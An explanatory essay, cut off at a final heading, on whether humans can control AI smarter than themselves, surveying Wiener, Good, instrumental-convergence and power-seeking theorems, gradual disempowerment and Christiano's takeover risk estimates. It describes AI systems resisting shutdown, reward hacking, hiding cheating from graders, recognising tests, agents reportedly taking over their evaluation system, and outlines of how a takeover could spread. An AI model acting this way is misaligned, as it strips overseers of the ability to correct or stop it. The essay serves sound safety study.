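# Whether humans can control AI systems smarter than themselves, and whether training can make such systems respect living beings

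## The two questions and the terms needed to follow them

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. One of its oldest problems concerns superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, though some developers intend to. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that his company was beginning to aim for superintelligence.

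The prospect raises two questions. The first is whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. Control here means being able to understand, stop, correct and redirect the system, even against its own aims. The second is whether training could give such a system a concern for living beings that lasts when nobody can enforce it. This second question is part of alignment, the work of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend or to hold the values they meant it to hold.

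Trained values matter more if people cannot keep control of a system, because those values are then the only safeguard and any error in them stays. While people keep control, the values are a second safeguard, and a developer who finds them defective can stop the system and train it again. A system with bad values may have reason to evade the people who would correct it, so a failure of values can lead to a failure of control. Developers can also put values into a system only while they still have the power to change it, so even someone who expects control to fail eventually needs it to last through training.

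According to *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same distinction between methods that limit what a superintelligence can do, such as confining it or running it on inferior hardware, and methods that shape its goals.

### Where the worry comes from

Fear of machines that take over is older than computers. Samuel Butler wrote about it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, cited the novel when he took up the idea. He did so in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a lecture for a BBC radio discussion programme. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), reproduces the main passage. Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that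 people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing allowed that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled.

Neither passage explains why the power switch might fail, but Norbert Wiener did. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*, he argued against the common belief that a machine can only give back what people put into it and must therefore always remain open to their interference. He based this on modest evidence from programs that learned to play checkers.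 After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could beat the person who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

Wiener's argument is mostly about speed. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but their understanding may arrive long after the machine has finished. A working off switch does not solve this, because an operator who cannot keep pace with the machine may not know until too late when to turn it off. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. He therefore linked the two questions, concluding that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

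None of this requires the machine to be smarter than its operator. Wiener thought greater intelligence added a further difficulty, which he illustrated with the Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." This argument is weaker than the one from speed, because the Greek had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, and whether a manufactured system must have any is part of what people now dispute.

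The British statistician I. J. Good explained how machines could overtake humans, as Turing had predicted. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase now means a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, states explicitly what Good left implicit, that each new system can build the next, and works out the mathematics of how fast the process could run.

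Good believed that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article in Gizmodo, writers who quote the passage almost always leave out this proviso, and Ord's quotation omits it too. The proviso matters because Good expected people to get the method of control from the machine rather than work it out themselves. The machine's advice is worth having only if the machine is already disposed to give it honestly, so in Good's picture control depends on a disposition that somebody has to put there beforehand.

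### What control consists of

Control over an AI system involves several abilities, and any of them can fail while others still work. Anthony Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* lists five: understanding a system, changing its goals, limiting its actions, overruling a particular decision, and shutting it down in an emergency. The paper argues that superintelligence would be uncontrollable in practice, but the list is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion.

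Operators may be able to shut down a system they do not understand. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reserves the word "control" for roughly this ability to keep or regain command of a situation when people can no longer comprehend or instruct the system by the normal means. But as Wiener's ataxia patient shows, the ability to shut a system down does not help people who do not know when to use it. Much research therefore goes into scalable oversight, the methods by which weaker judges, human or AI, supervise stronger systems.

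Changing a system's goals is different from stopping it. A developer can retrain a model and see its behaviour improve without learning what else has changed inside it. Retraining also has no effect on copies already running on other people's computers. A developer can limit what a system is able to do, for example by denying it internet access, without understanding its goals. But the limit holds only as long as the system finds no way around it, and most of the permissions that make a system useful also loosen its limits.

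A person may have the formal power to overrule a decision but be unable to use it effectively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that someone can approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. According to the paper, effective intervention requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. People do not have to approve every action by hand, because restricted permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can do some of this work.

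Shutdown looks like the simplest of the five abilities, but an organisation may keep the authority to switch a system off and have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines a human as "vigilant" if they request shutdown whenever it is needed, and a system as "shutdown instructable" if it preserves that vigilance and obeys the request. Obedience alone is not enough, because an obedient system could still manipulate people into never asking. Even a system that meets both conditions can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant human need not request a shutdown that would do serious damage.

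Stopping a system also does not undo what it has done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision), using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends that developers place these mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct, retrain or switch it off. Its purpose is also control, but it depends on training because it is a disposition of the system rather than a property of the machinery.

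Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act on their own aims and people can no longer stop or correct them. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, is stricter, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature discusses the loss at length without first establishing what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this wider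 definition, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and can lose it without any machine gaining it. The narrower sense suits the question of whether people can govern a superior system, but the wider one is a useful warning that someone with a working off switch could still lose much of the control it was meant to provide.

### How developers train a language model

The present debate centres on language models and agents built on them. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, usually in four stages.

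Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge and varied collection, and after each error, training adjusts it slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. This stage gives the model its grasp of language and most of its knowledge of the world. It does not give the model one settled outlook, because the texts come from people with very different characters and the model is trained to continue any of them.

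Midtraining continues the same exercise on documents that the developer has chosen more carefully. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still has no standard definition. The second paper uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later stages, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than the later stages, in which specialised material is mixed with general text so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers in this phase put the quality of data ahead of quantity and lower the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) from a plateau to nearly zero, which can help consolidate what the model has learned. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics,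 coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts among the abilities that midtraining strengthens, and *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a way to expand what a model can do. A developer can also choose documents about how an AI system ought to behave, since nothing in the procedure restricts it to skills.

Fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, often with far less text than is used in pretraining. It turns a program that continues any text into an assistant that responds in a particular manner and within particular rules.

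In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs or actions, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can therefore learn behaviour that no example contained, which makes the method both useful and risky. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Wiener gave an example of this in 1960, imagining a machine that learns strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules for victory and wins "on points" at the cost of national survival.

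Some developers also write a constitution, a statement of the values and priorities they train the model to hold. They can use this text, or material derived from it, at more than one stage of training. The problem of generalisation is whether what the model learns carries over to situations that were not in its training.

### Holding a value, and which value to hold

All four stages act on what a model produces, so two models could earn identical scores for kindness, one because concern for others guides its choices and the other because it has learnt what evaluators reward. A model that acts on a value only when doing so is rewarded behaves as if it held that value. To hold the value, it must also act on it when nobody is checking, when another aim conflicts with it, and when the situation is new. This distinction concerns what guides a model's choices and implies nothing about whether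 the model has experiences.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, argues against optimists that shaping a system's behaviour need not make it adopt human values as goals, even if it learns what people value. Good behaviour across a wide range of tests is still evidence that a system holds a value, much as it is with people. That evidence is weaker if the system can recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models could distinguish testing from real use.

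It also matters whether the value to be trained is respect or care. Respecting a being means not interfering with it and not using it for one's own ends, while caring for it means promoting its good. A system could have one without the other. If it respected people but didn't care for them, it might leave them alone during a famine that it could end. A system with care but no respect might overrule a patient who refuses treatment. It might also resist shutdown because people would be worse off without it, so care alone can work against control. Respect requires less than care, but a powerful system could violate it without any hostility. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a system that cools the planet to save energy on cooling its computers.

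Either attitude must be directed at some being. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Moral theories differ on which beings qualify, but in many of them the answer depends on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad.

Two claims about intelligence and goals affect how much depends on training. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, a superintelligence will not become considerate merely by being intelligent. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a system reasons to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed. If both claims are true, a system without concern for others could threaten them while pursuing an unrelated goal.

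### Where systems stand in October 2026

As of October 2026, AI systems are ahead of the best humans in some fields and behind them in others, so none is a superintelligence. Specialised programs overtook the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. General-purpose systems now take part in AI research. Ord, writing in August 2026, cites systems that help write the code for their successors and run experiments to improve other models, and he treats this as partial automation of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that capabilities which could undermine human control had improved in test settings over the previous year, but that there was still too little evidence to determine whether, or how, they would grow into a risk of losing control.

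## The case that control is lost once systems exceed the smartest humans

When Wiener denied that complete subservience could go with complete intelligence, he had only the example of the Greek slave to support him. Later writers have built a fuller argument for much the same conclusion. It has three premises:

1. A system far more capable than people would win a serious conflict with them.
2. Most goals would give such a system reasons to survive, to gain resources and to stop people from changing it.
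3. Present methods of training do not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.

If all three are true, such a system has a reason to resist its developers' corrections and the ability to succeed. The argument needs all three, because a very capable system with the goals its developers wanted may have no reason to resist them, and developers can correct a weak system that has the wrong goals. Some versions of the case need less. Anthony Aguirre thinks people would lose control even of a system with the intended goals, and Jan Kulveit and his colleagues think people could lose control without any conflict.

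### The capability gap

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would have such a lead, and they compare the conflict to chess. A person playing the best chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict the program's moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as the program. They conclude that being unable to describe how a superintelligence would win is no reason to feel safe.

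The comparison with chess makes the argument look stronger than it is, because chess players start with equal forces. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen and has time to think can beat the strongest program. In a conflict with AI systems, people would start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armies, so the first premise depends on how quickly they would lose that advantage.

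Those who accept the premise expect humans to lose control quickly. One is Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots. He thinks four more years of progress like that since 2018 could bring billions of systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster (BetaKit, 2026). He expects them to be able to break into computers, manipulate people, design new weapons and commandeer robots. He also thinks it would be hard to get people to agree to switch them off, because a country or company that did so while its rivals did not would be at a disadvantage, and the systems could disrupt efforts to reach an agreement.

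Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in August 2026 that people would not keep control of smarter AI systems by "just outthinking them so they can't escape", according to Egan's *Godfather of AI*. He also said of cyberattacks that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. The same imbalance faces anyone who tries to confine a system that is trying to escape. Hinton doesn't consider the situation hopeless, because he thinks people might still make such systems care about them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that in December 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years.

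On this view, this danger differs from other technological disasters because the failed system keeps acting. In *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts it with a plane crash and with nuclear contamination. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but a misaligned system with enough ability would also work against efforts to repair the damage.

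Some people doubt that the gap could become so wide. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira interviewed Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, and one of their main disagreements was over whether the ceiling on intelligence is very high. If more intelligence soon stops bringing much more power, a system could surpass every human and still lack a decisive advantage. Such an advantage is most plausible for a system far beyond human ability with wide access to networks and money, and much less plausible for one that is slightly better than the best experts and works under tight restrictions.

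### Why most goals favour staying switched on

A capable system threatens people only if it has some reason to act against them. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal could provide that reason, without malice or a fear of death. His example was a robot built to play chess. A robot whose only goal is to win has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games once it is off. It also has reasons to copy itself to other machines, acquire more computing power, and protect its goal, because a later version with a different goal would win fewer games. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

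Bostrom turned this into the general thesis of instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The widely useful aims he lists include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The thesis is about what a system has reason to do, and it allows exceptions. For example, a system that expected others to achieve its goal equally well without it would have little reason to survive.

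A system can do best by avoiding shutdown even if nobody has given it a desire to survive. Suppose it can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Suppose also that its goal assigns each of the four outcomes a value drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so the system does best by staying on in three quarters of draws. If staying on lets it choose among *n* outcomes, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is 99. These shares are the same for any continuous distribution.

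Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and a reward function gives each state a number. They defined the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward at *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward an agent can collect starting from *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. The average runs over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the factor in front turns a total into a reward per step. A state has high power if an agent there could do well at many goals.

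The theorem by Turner and colleagues does not require goals to be drawn at random. In the small example, any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. Of these, 18 put the highest value on the staying-on side, so three quarters of the rearrangements of any such goal favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds whenever the outcomes available through one choice include a relabelled copy of those available through another. For an agent that cares enough about the distant future, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the wider choice as favour the narrower one, and usually many more do. The theorem covers shutdown because shutdown typically closes off outcomes.

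One objection is that developers train a system towards particular behaviour, which can include accepting shutdown, rather than picking goals at random or rearranging them. In the small example, if the off outcome takes the best of three draws while each of the others gets one, the chance that staying on is best falls from three quarters to one half. Giving the off outcome more draws makes shutdown more likely than not to be best. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that a count of possible functions would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise. The great majority of functions that fit a network's training data give bad answers on new data, but networks still generalise because training heavily favours some functions over others. Turner himself has since warned against using theorems about optimal agents to predict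 how trained networks will behave.

Defenders reply that training could favour staying on more strongly than a random draw would, unless developers deliberately train against it. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that is off can't finish them. The longer and more open-ended the task, the more reward an agent can lose by being interrupted. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also showed, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), that the result does not require perfectly optimal agents. It extends to many decision procedures whose outcomes can be redirected by changing a setting, such as what the procedure is rewarded for. But their proof is again about how many settings lead to power-seeking, and does not show which setting training will produce.

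In *Instrumental Divergence?* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list. Even for randomly selected desires, he found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve one's desires and allow more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the result supports Bostrom's fears only weakly. The second premise therefore gives good reason to expect that a far-sighted system with the wrong goal would resist shutdown. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a system, so the argument relies on its third premise for that.

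### Training and the goals it leaves behind

Developers do not write a model's goals into it. Aguirre stresses in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody can yet interpret the parameters that training produces, so developers can measure a model's score without knowing what goal produced it. Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

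Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow such systems rather than craft them, and they use human evolution to illustrate the danger. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced creatures who enjoy sweet food and sex. For most of human history, those desires helped genes spread. Then people invented artificial sweeteners and contraceptives, which let them satisfy the same desires without that effect. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with wants that fit its training but lead to different behaviour once it has new options. They think the best way to satisfy those wants would almost certainly not include people, who use resources and might build a rival system.

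Evolution is a poor model of a developer in some respects. Unlike evolution, a developer can plan ahead, choose the training material, examine the results and train again. Many human desires have also stayed close to what selection favoured, such as parents' love for their children. The comparison shows that a process can produce desires that differ from its target, but not how much they will differ in a system that people shape on purpose.

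Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these advantages help only while mistakes are survivable. Developers can learn from a weak system that misbehaves, but they get no second attempt with the first system strong enough to defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground, but its success depends on conditions that exist only after launch, when they can no longer fetch it back for repairs. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence.

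A system may recognise when it is being tested, and training that punishes visible misconduct may teach it to hide misconduct. In Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, Holden Karnofsky still expects some warning signs, but he thinks they could be ambiguous and that companies would have to interpret them quickly while under pressure to release their products.

Specialists who share the concern differ widely on how bad the prospects are. Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, who expects a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence. Irving thinks the leading companies' plans for keeping superintelligence under control could work in combination, but he is alarmed that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that failure is close to certain. The evolutionary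 comparison doesn't support that claim without the further assumption that lessons from weaker systems will mostly fail to transfer.

### Whether anyone could check a system before running it

If training cannot guarantee good goals, developers might instead examine each system before letting it act. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in the 2021 journal version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no general method can do this. Their proof borrows from Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they call a question undecidable if no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

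Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program *P* that does no harm itself, one could write a second program that runs *P* and then does something harmful. The second program harms people if and only if *P* finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether *P* finishes, for every *P*. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

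The proof is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a method that works for all programs, while a developer only needs to know about one program. The halting problem is undecidable, for example, yet a program that only prints a single word will clearly finish. Engineers prove useful facts about particular programs by writing them in a form that makes the proof possible. A checker could also reject every program it can't prove harmless. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, though the calculation would be too large to carry out.

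The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies equally to a checker for spreadsheet macros, and people can still use spreadsheets. The obstacles to controlling a real superintelligence are more practical. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything people mean by it, and nobody can prove much of interest about how a network with billions of parameters will act in an open world. These problems may be insoluble, but Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that they are.

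### Losing control without a takeover

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that solving these problems would still leave people without control. Part of his case repeats the premises above, that control is adversarial and that people would be the slower and less capable side. But he also considers a superintelligence with perfectly good intentions, and compares the people overseeing it to a chief executive who experiences months of her company's work as a single day. Her staff may be entirely loyal, yet she can only approve summaries of decisions that she has no time to understand. If she insisted on reviewing everything herself, the company would lose the speed that made it worth having and fall behind its competitors.

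This is Wiener's argument from speed, without the assumption of hostility. It is a strong argument against control in the demanding sense, where people understand a system and can overrule its particular decisions. It is weaker against the power to dismiss. If the executive's staff bring her bad news without prompting and would leave when asked, she keeps a valuable form of control even though she cannot follow their work. But she depends on their honesty and their willingness to go. Training would have to give an AI system those dispositions, so if Aguirre is right, people would rely on trained values even for the control they keep.

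Aguirre proposes not building such systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he recommends building powerful tools that lack at least one of them. He would enforce this through legal and hardware limits on the computing power available for training and running AI. He expects superhuman general systems to take power rather than give it to whoever builds them, which would defeat the purpose of racing to build them.

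Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, which the paper attributes partly to their dependence on human participation. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and must give some weight to what those people want. As AI systems take over this work, institutions lose a practical reason to look after human interests. People may keep the right to vote or own shares but lose the leverage that made others respect those rights. The losses also reinforce one another, since firms that no longer depend on people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

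In this account, humans lose control gradually, and each step could be a reasonable decision by a firm or ministry that would fall behind if it kept relying on slower human judgement. No single system has to seize power or even disobey its owner. An off switch is little help because there is no moment when a particular system needs switching off. Casper thinks a version of this is more likely than a rogue superintelligence. He told Shapira that he worries about a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI and an enfeebled public. He would also halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, which makes sense if one regards the creators as a large part of the danger.

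People with loyal AI advisers might notice what was happening and vote to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough while competition continued. They have no case of AI-driven disempowerment to cite, so they draw on history, including states that live on oil revenue and can neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. That record is mixed. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. The comparison suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which institutions exist before people lose their economic leverage.

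### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano also argues that AI could take over, but he replaces the random goals in the power-seeking theorem with one he thinks training actually produces. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and spoke for himself rather than the board. He defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military.

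Christiano's account begins with reinforcement learning, in which some systems learn to cheat because cheating sometimes scores better than honest work. Developers then penalise the cheating they detect. This makes both honest work and undetected cheating more attractive, and he says that systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If a system still pursues high scores when it works in the world, whoever checks and grades its work can keep it from getting them. The surest way for the system to get a high score is then to control the grading and leave people unable to take that control back.

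Instrumental convergence then leads such systems to seek control, because control is useful for almost any goal. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, relaying the Daily Mail, gives Christiano's outline of how a takeover might grow. The systems would first gain control of one company, then spread over the internet, take over other organisations and win some people to their side, until nobody could reverse the process. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents took over the system that was evaluating them, followed nearly the same course on a small scale. However, he says those agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

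Those two missing elements account for much of the gap between cheating on a test and taking over. In the newsletter thezvi (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's alarm, lists several ways the sequence could stop early. A system might get its high score and have no interest in further control, or decide that a takeover was too risky. People might notice the problem in time to fix it. Cheating on a test is evidence that training can produce a system that wants the score more than the task, but it is weaker evidence that such a system would plan far enough ahead, and on a large enough scale, to want power over governments.

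Christiano has also put numbers on the risk, which reports often quote without their conditions. In September, he gave his first estimate of the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He gave later estimates in the lectures and in a podcast published on 16 November, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

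| Where he gave it | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, statement of 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| Christiano, statement of 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| Christiano, first lecture | AI takeover | Three years | Realistic policy responses | "High", with no number |
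| Christiano, first lecture | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build as fast and as easily as they can | About a coin flip |
| Podcast, from Constantin | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Podcast, from Constantin | AI takeover | One year | Developers race ahead without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |
| Podcast, from Constantin | Superintelligence | One year | The industry does not slow down | About one third |

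Only the one-year figures can be compared directly, and they suggest that his estimate rose from 4% to somewhere near 10% in about two months. The coin flip describes what he would expect if developers took the fastest and easiest route, which he hopes they won't, so it doesn't revise the 15%. The podcast figures are a one in three chance that an unrestrained industry builds superintelligence within the year and a takeover risk above 10% over the same period. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that more than three in ten of the cases where it is built would end in takeover before the year was out.

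The change came mainly from his view of how fast AI is improving. Infobae reports that in September he gave even odds to a sustained acceleration of AI progress, and that by November he had raised the probability to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data. A surge of mathematical results from AI systems in October influenced him, as did evidence from inside Anthropic about how much its models speed up its own research. So the change is more about how soon dangerous systems might arrive than about how they would behave.

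Christiano told his audience that any figure is somebody's opinion, because there is no quantitative model of such an event and no set of similar past events from which to take a frequency. In September he had warned that his estimates were neither precise nor stable, and the November figures confirmed this. Other researchers with access to much the same evidence disagree with him and with one another. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, expects AI to worsen cyberattacks and the threat of biological weapons, but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction in the near term.

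Christiano thinks the outcome is still open. He told the podcast that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thought would take at least some months and perhaps a year. If a company slowed down only after building a dangerous system, he argued, a rival might steal the work and continue it. He acknowledged that few people in the industry share this view. Companies now supervise their strongest models with methods such as having weaker models monitor them and reading their written reasoning, but he complains that nobody has yet shown that these methods work.

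## The case that humans can keep control of more capable systems

People who expect humans to stay in charge dispute different parts of the argument that humans will lose control. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Katja Grace doubt that a more intelligent system would win a conflict with people. Yoshua Bengio, Eric Drexler and Yann LeCun think developers can build very capable systems that have no reason to start such a conflict. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, says that forecasts of catastrophe have no scientific basis. Other researchers take the danger seriously and try to design systems that people could still correct even if the systems were more capable than they are.

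### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously over decades while people stayed in charge of them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A capable system gains power when people connect it to money, machinery or networks, which they can choose not to do. They also object to comparing a machine with an unaided human brain. Modern people have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools. People facing a hostile AI system would have AI tools of their own, though this helps only if those tools keep doing what people want.

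Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar point about knowledge. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from what other people worked out and passed on. Grace applies this to weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She therefore expects a system somewhat cleverer than any human to speed up a project, but not to outdo a whole society.

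Intelligence also seems to give people only modest power over one another. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also give people power. An AI system starts with none of these, and its owner collects the payment for any valuable work it does.

These points count strongly against a sudden takeover by one system slightly above human level. They are much weaker against the billions of fast systems that Christiano describes, which would amount to a society of their own. Grace accepts this, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. She also sees a constant risk that persuasive systems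 would talk people into giving them power. So her argument is mainly a reason to expect more time to learn how to manage such systems, though people might waste it.

People already live with agents more capable than any individual. Grace takes the standard argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power, and can do things no single person can. The argument would imply that they destroy humanity, yet people mostly keep them in check. Grace expects the reply that corporations are made of people, or are not intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. In that case, she says, the argument about AI has to include those differences as premises.

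One difference is that a corporation needs employees, who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of dependence is much of the reason institutions keep serving people. A company run by AI systems would lack it. The comparison with armies has the same weakness. Generals could overthrow most elected governments but usually don't, partly because officers and soldiers believe they shouldn't.

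Narayanan and Kapoor rely on safeguards that do not depend on such beliefs. An operator can give a system only the permissions its task requires, keep records for auditors, and install circuit breakers that halt it when its behaviour leaves a set range. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, so a system that badly misinterpreted its instructions would usually fail early and do little damage.

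They differ most from Yudkowsky and Soares on that last expectation. It is reasonable for systems that are merely incompetent, because one that can't follow instructions in a warehouse is unlikely to be deployed in a power station. It is less reassuring about a system that behaves well on minor work because it has more to gain by misbehaving later. Their case also assumes that organisations adopt AI slowly enough to learn from its failures, so it depends partly on the speed of AI progress.

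### Systems without aims of their own

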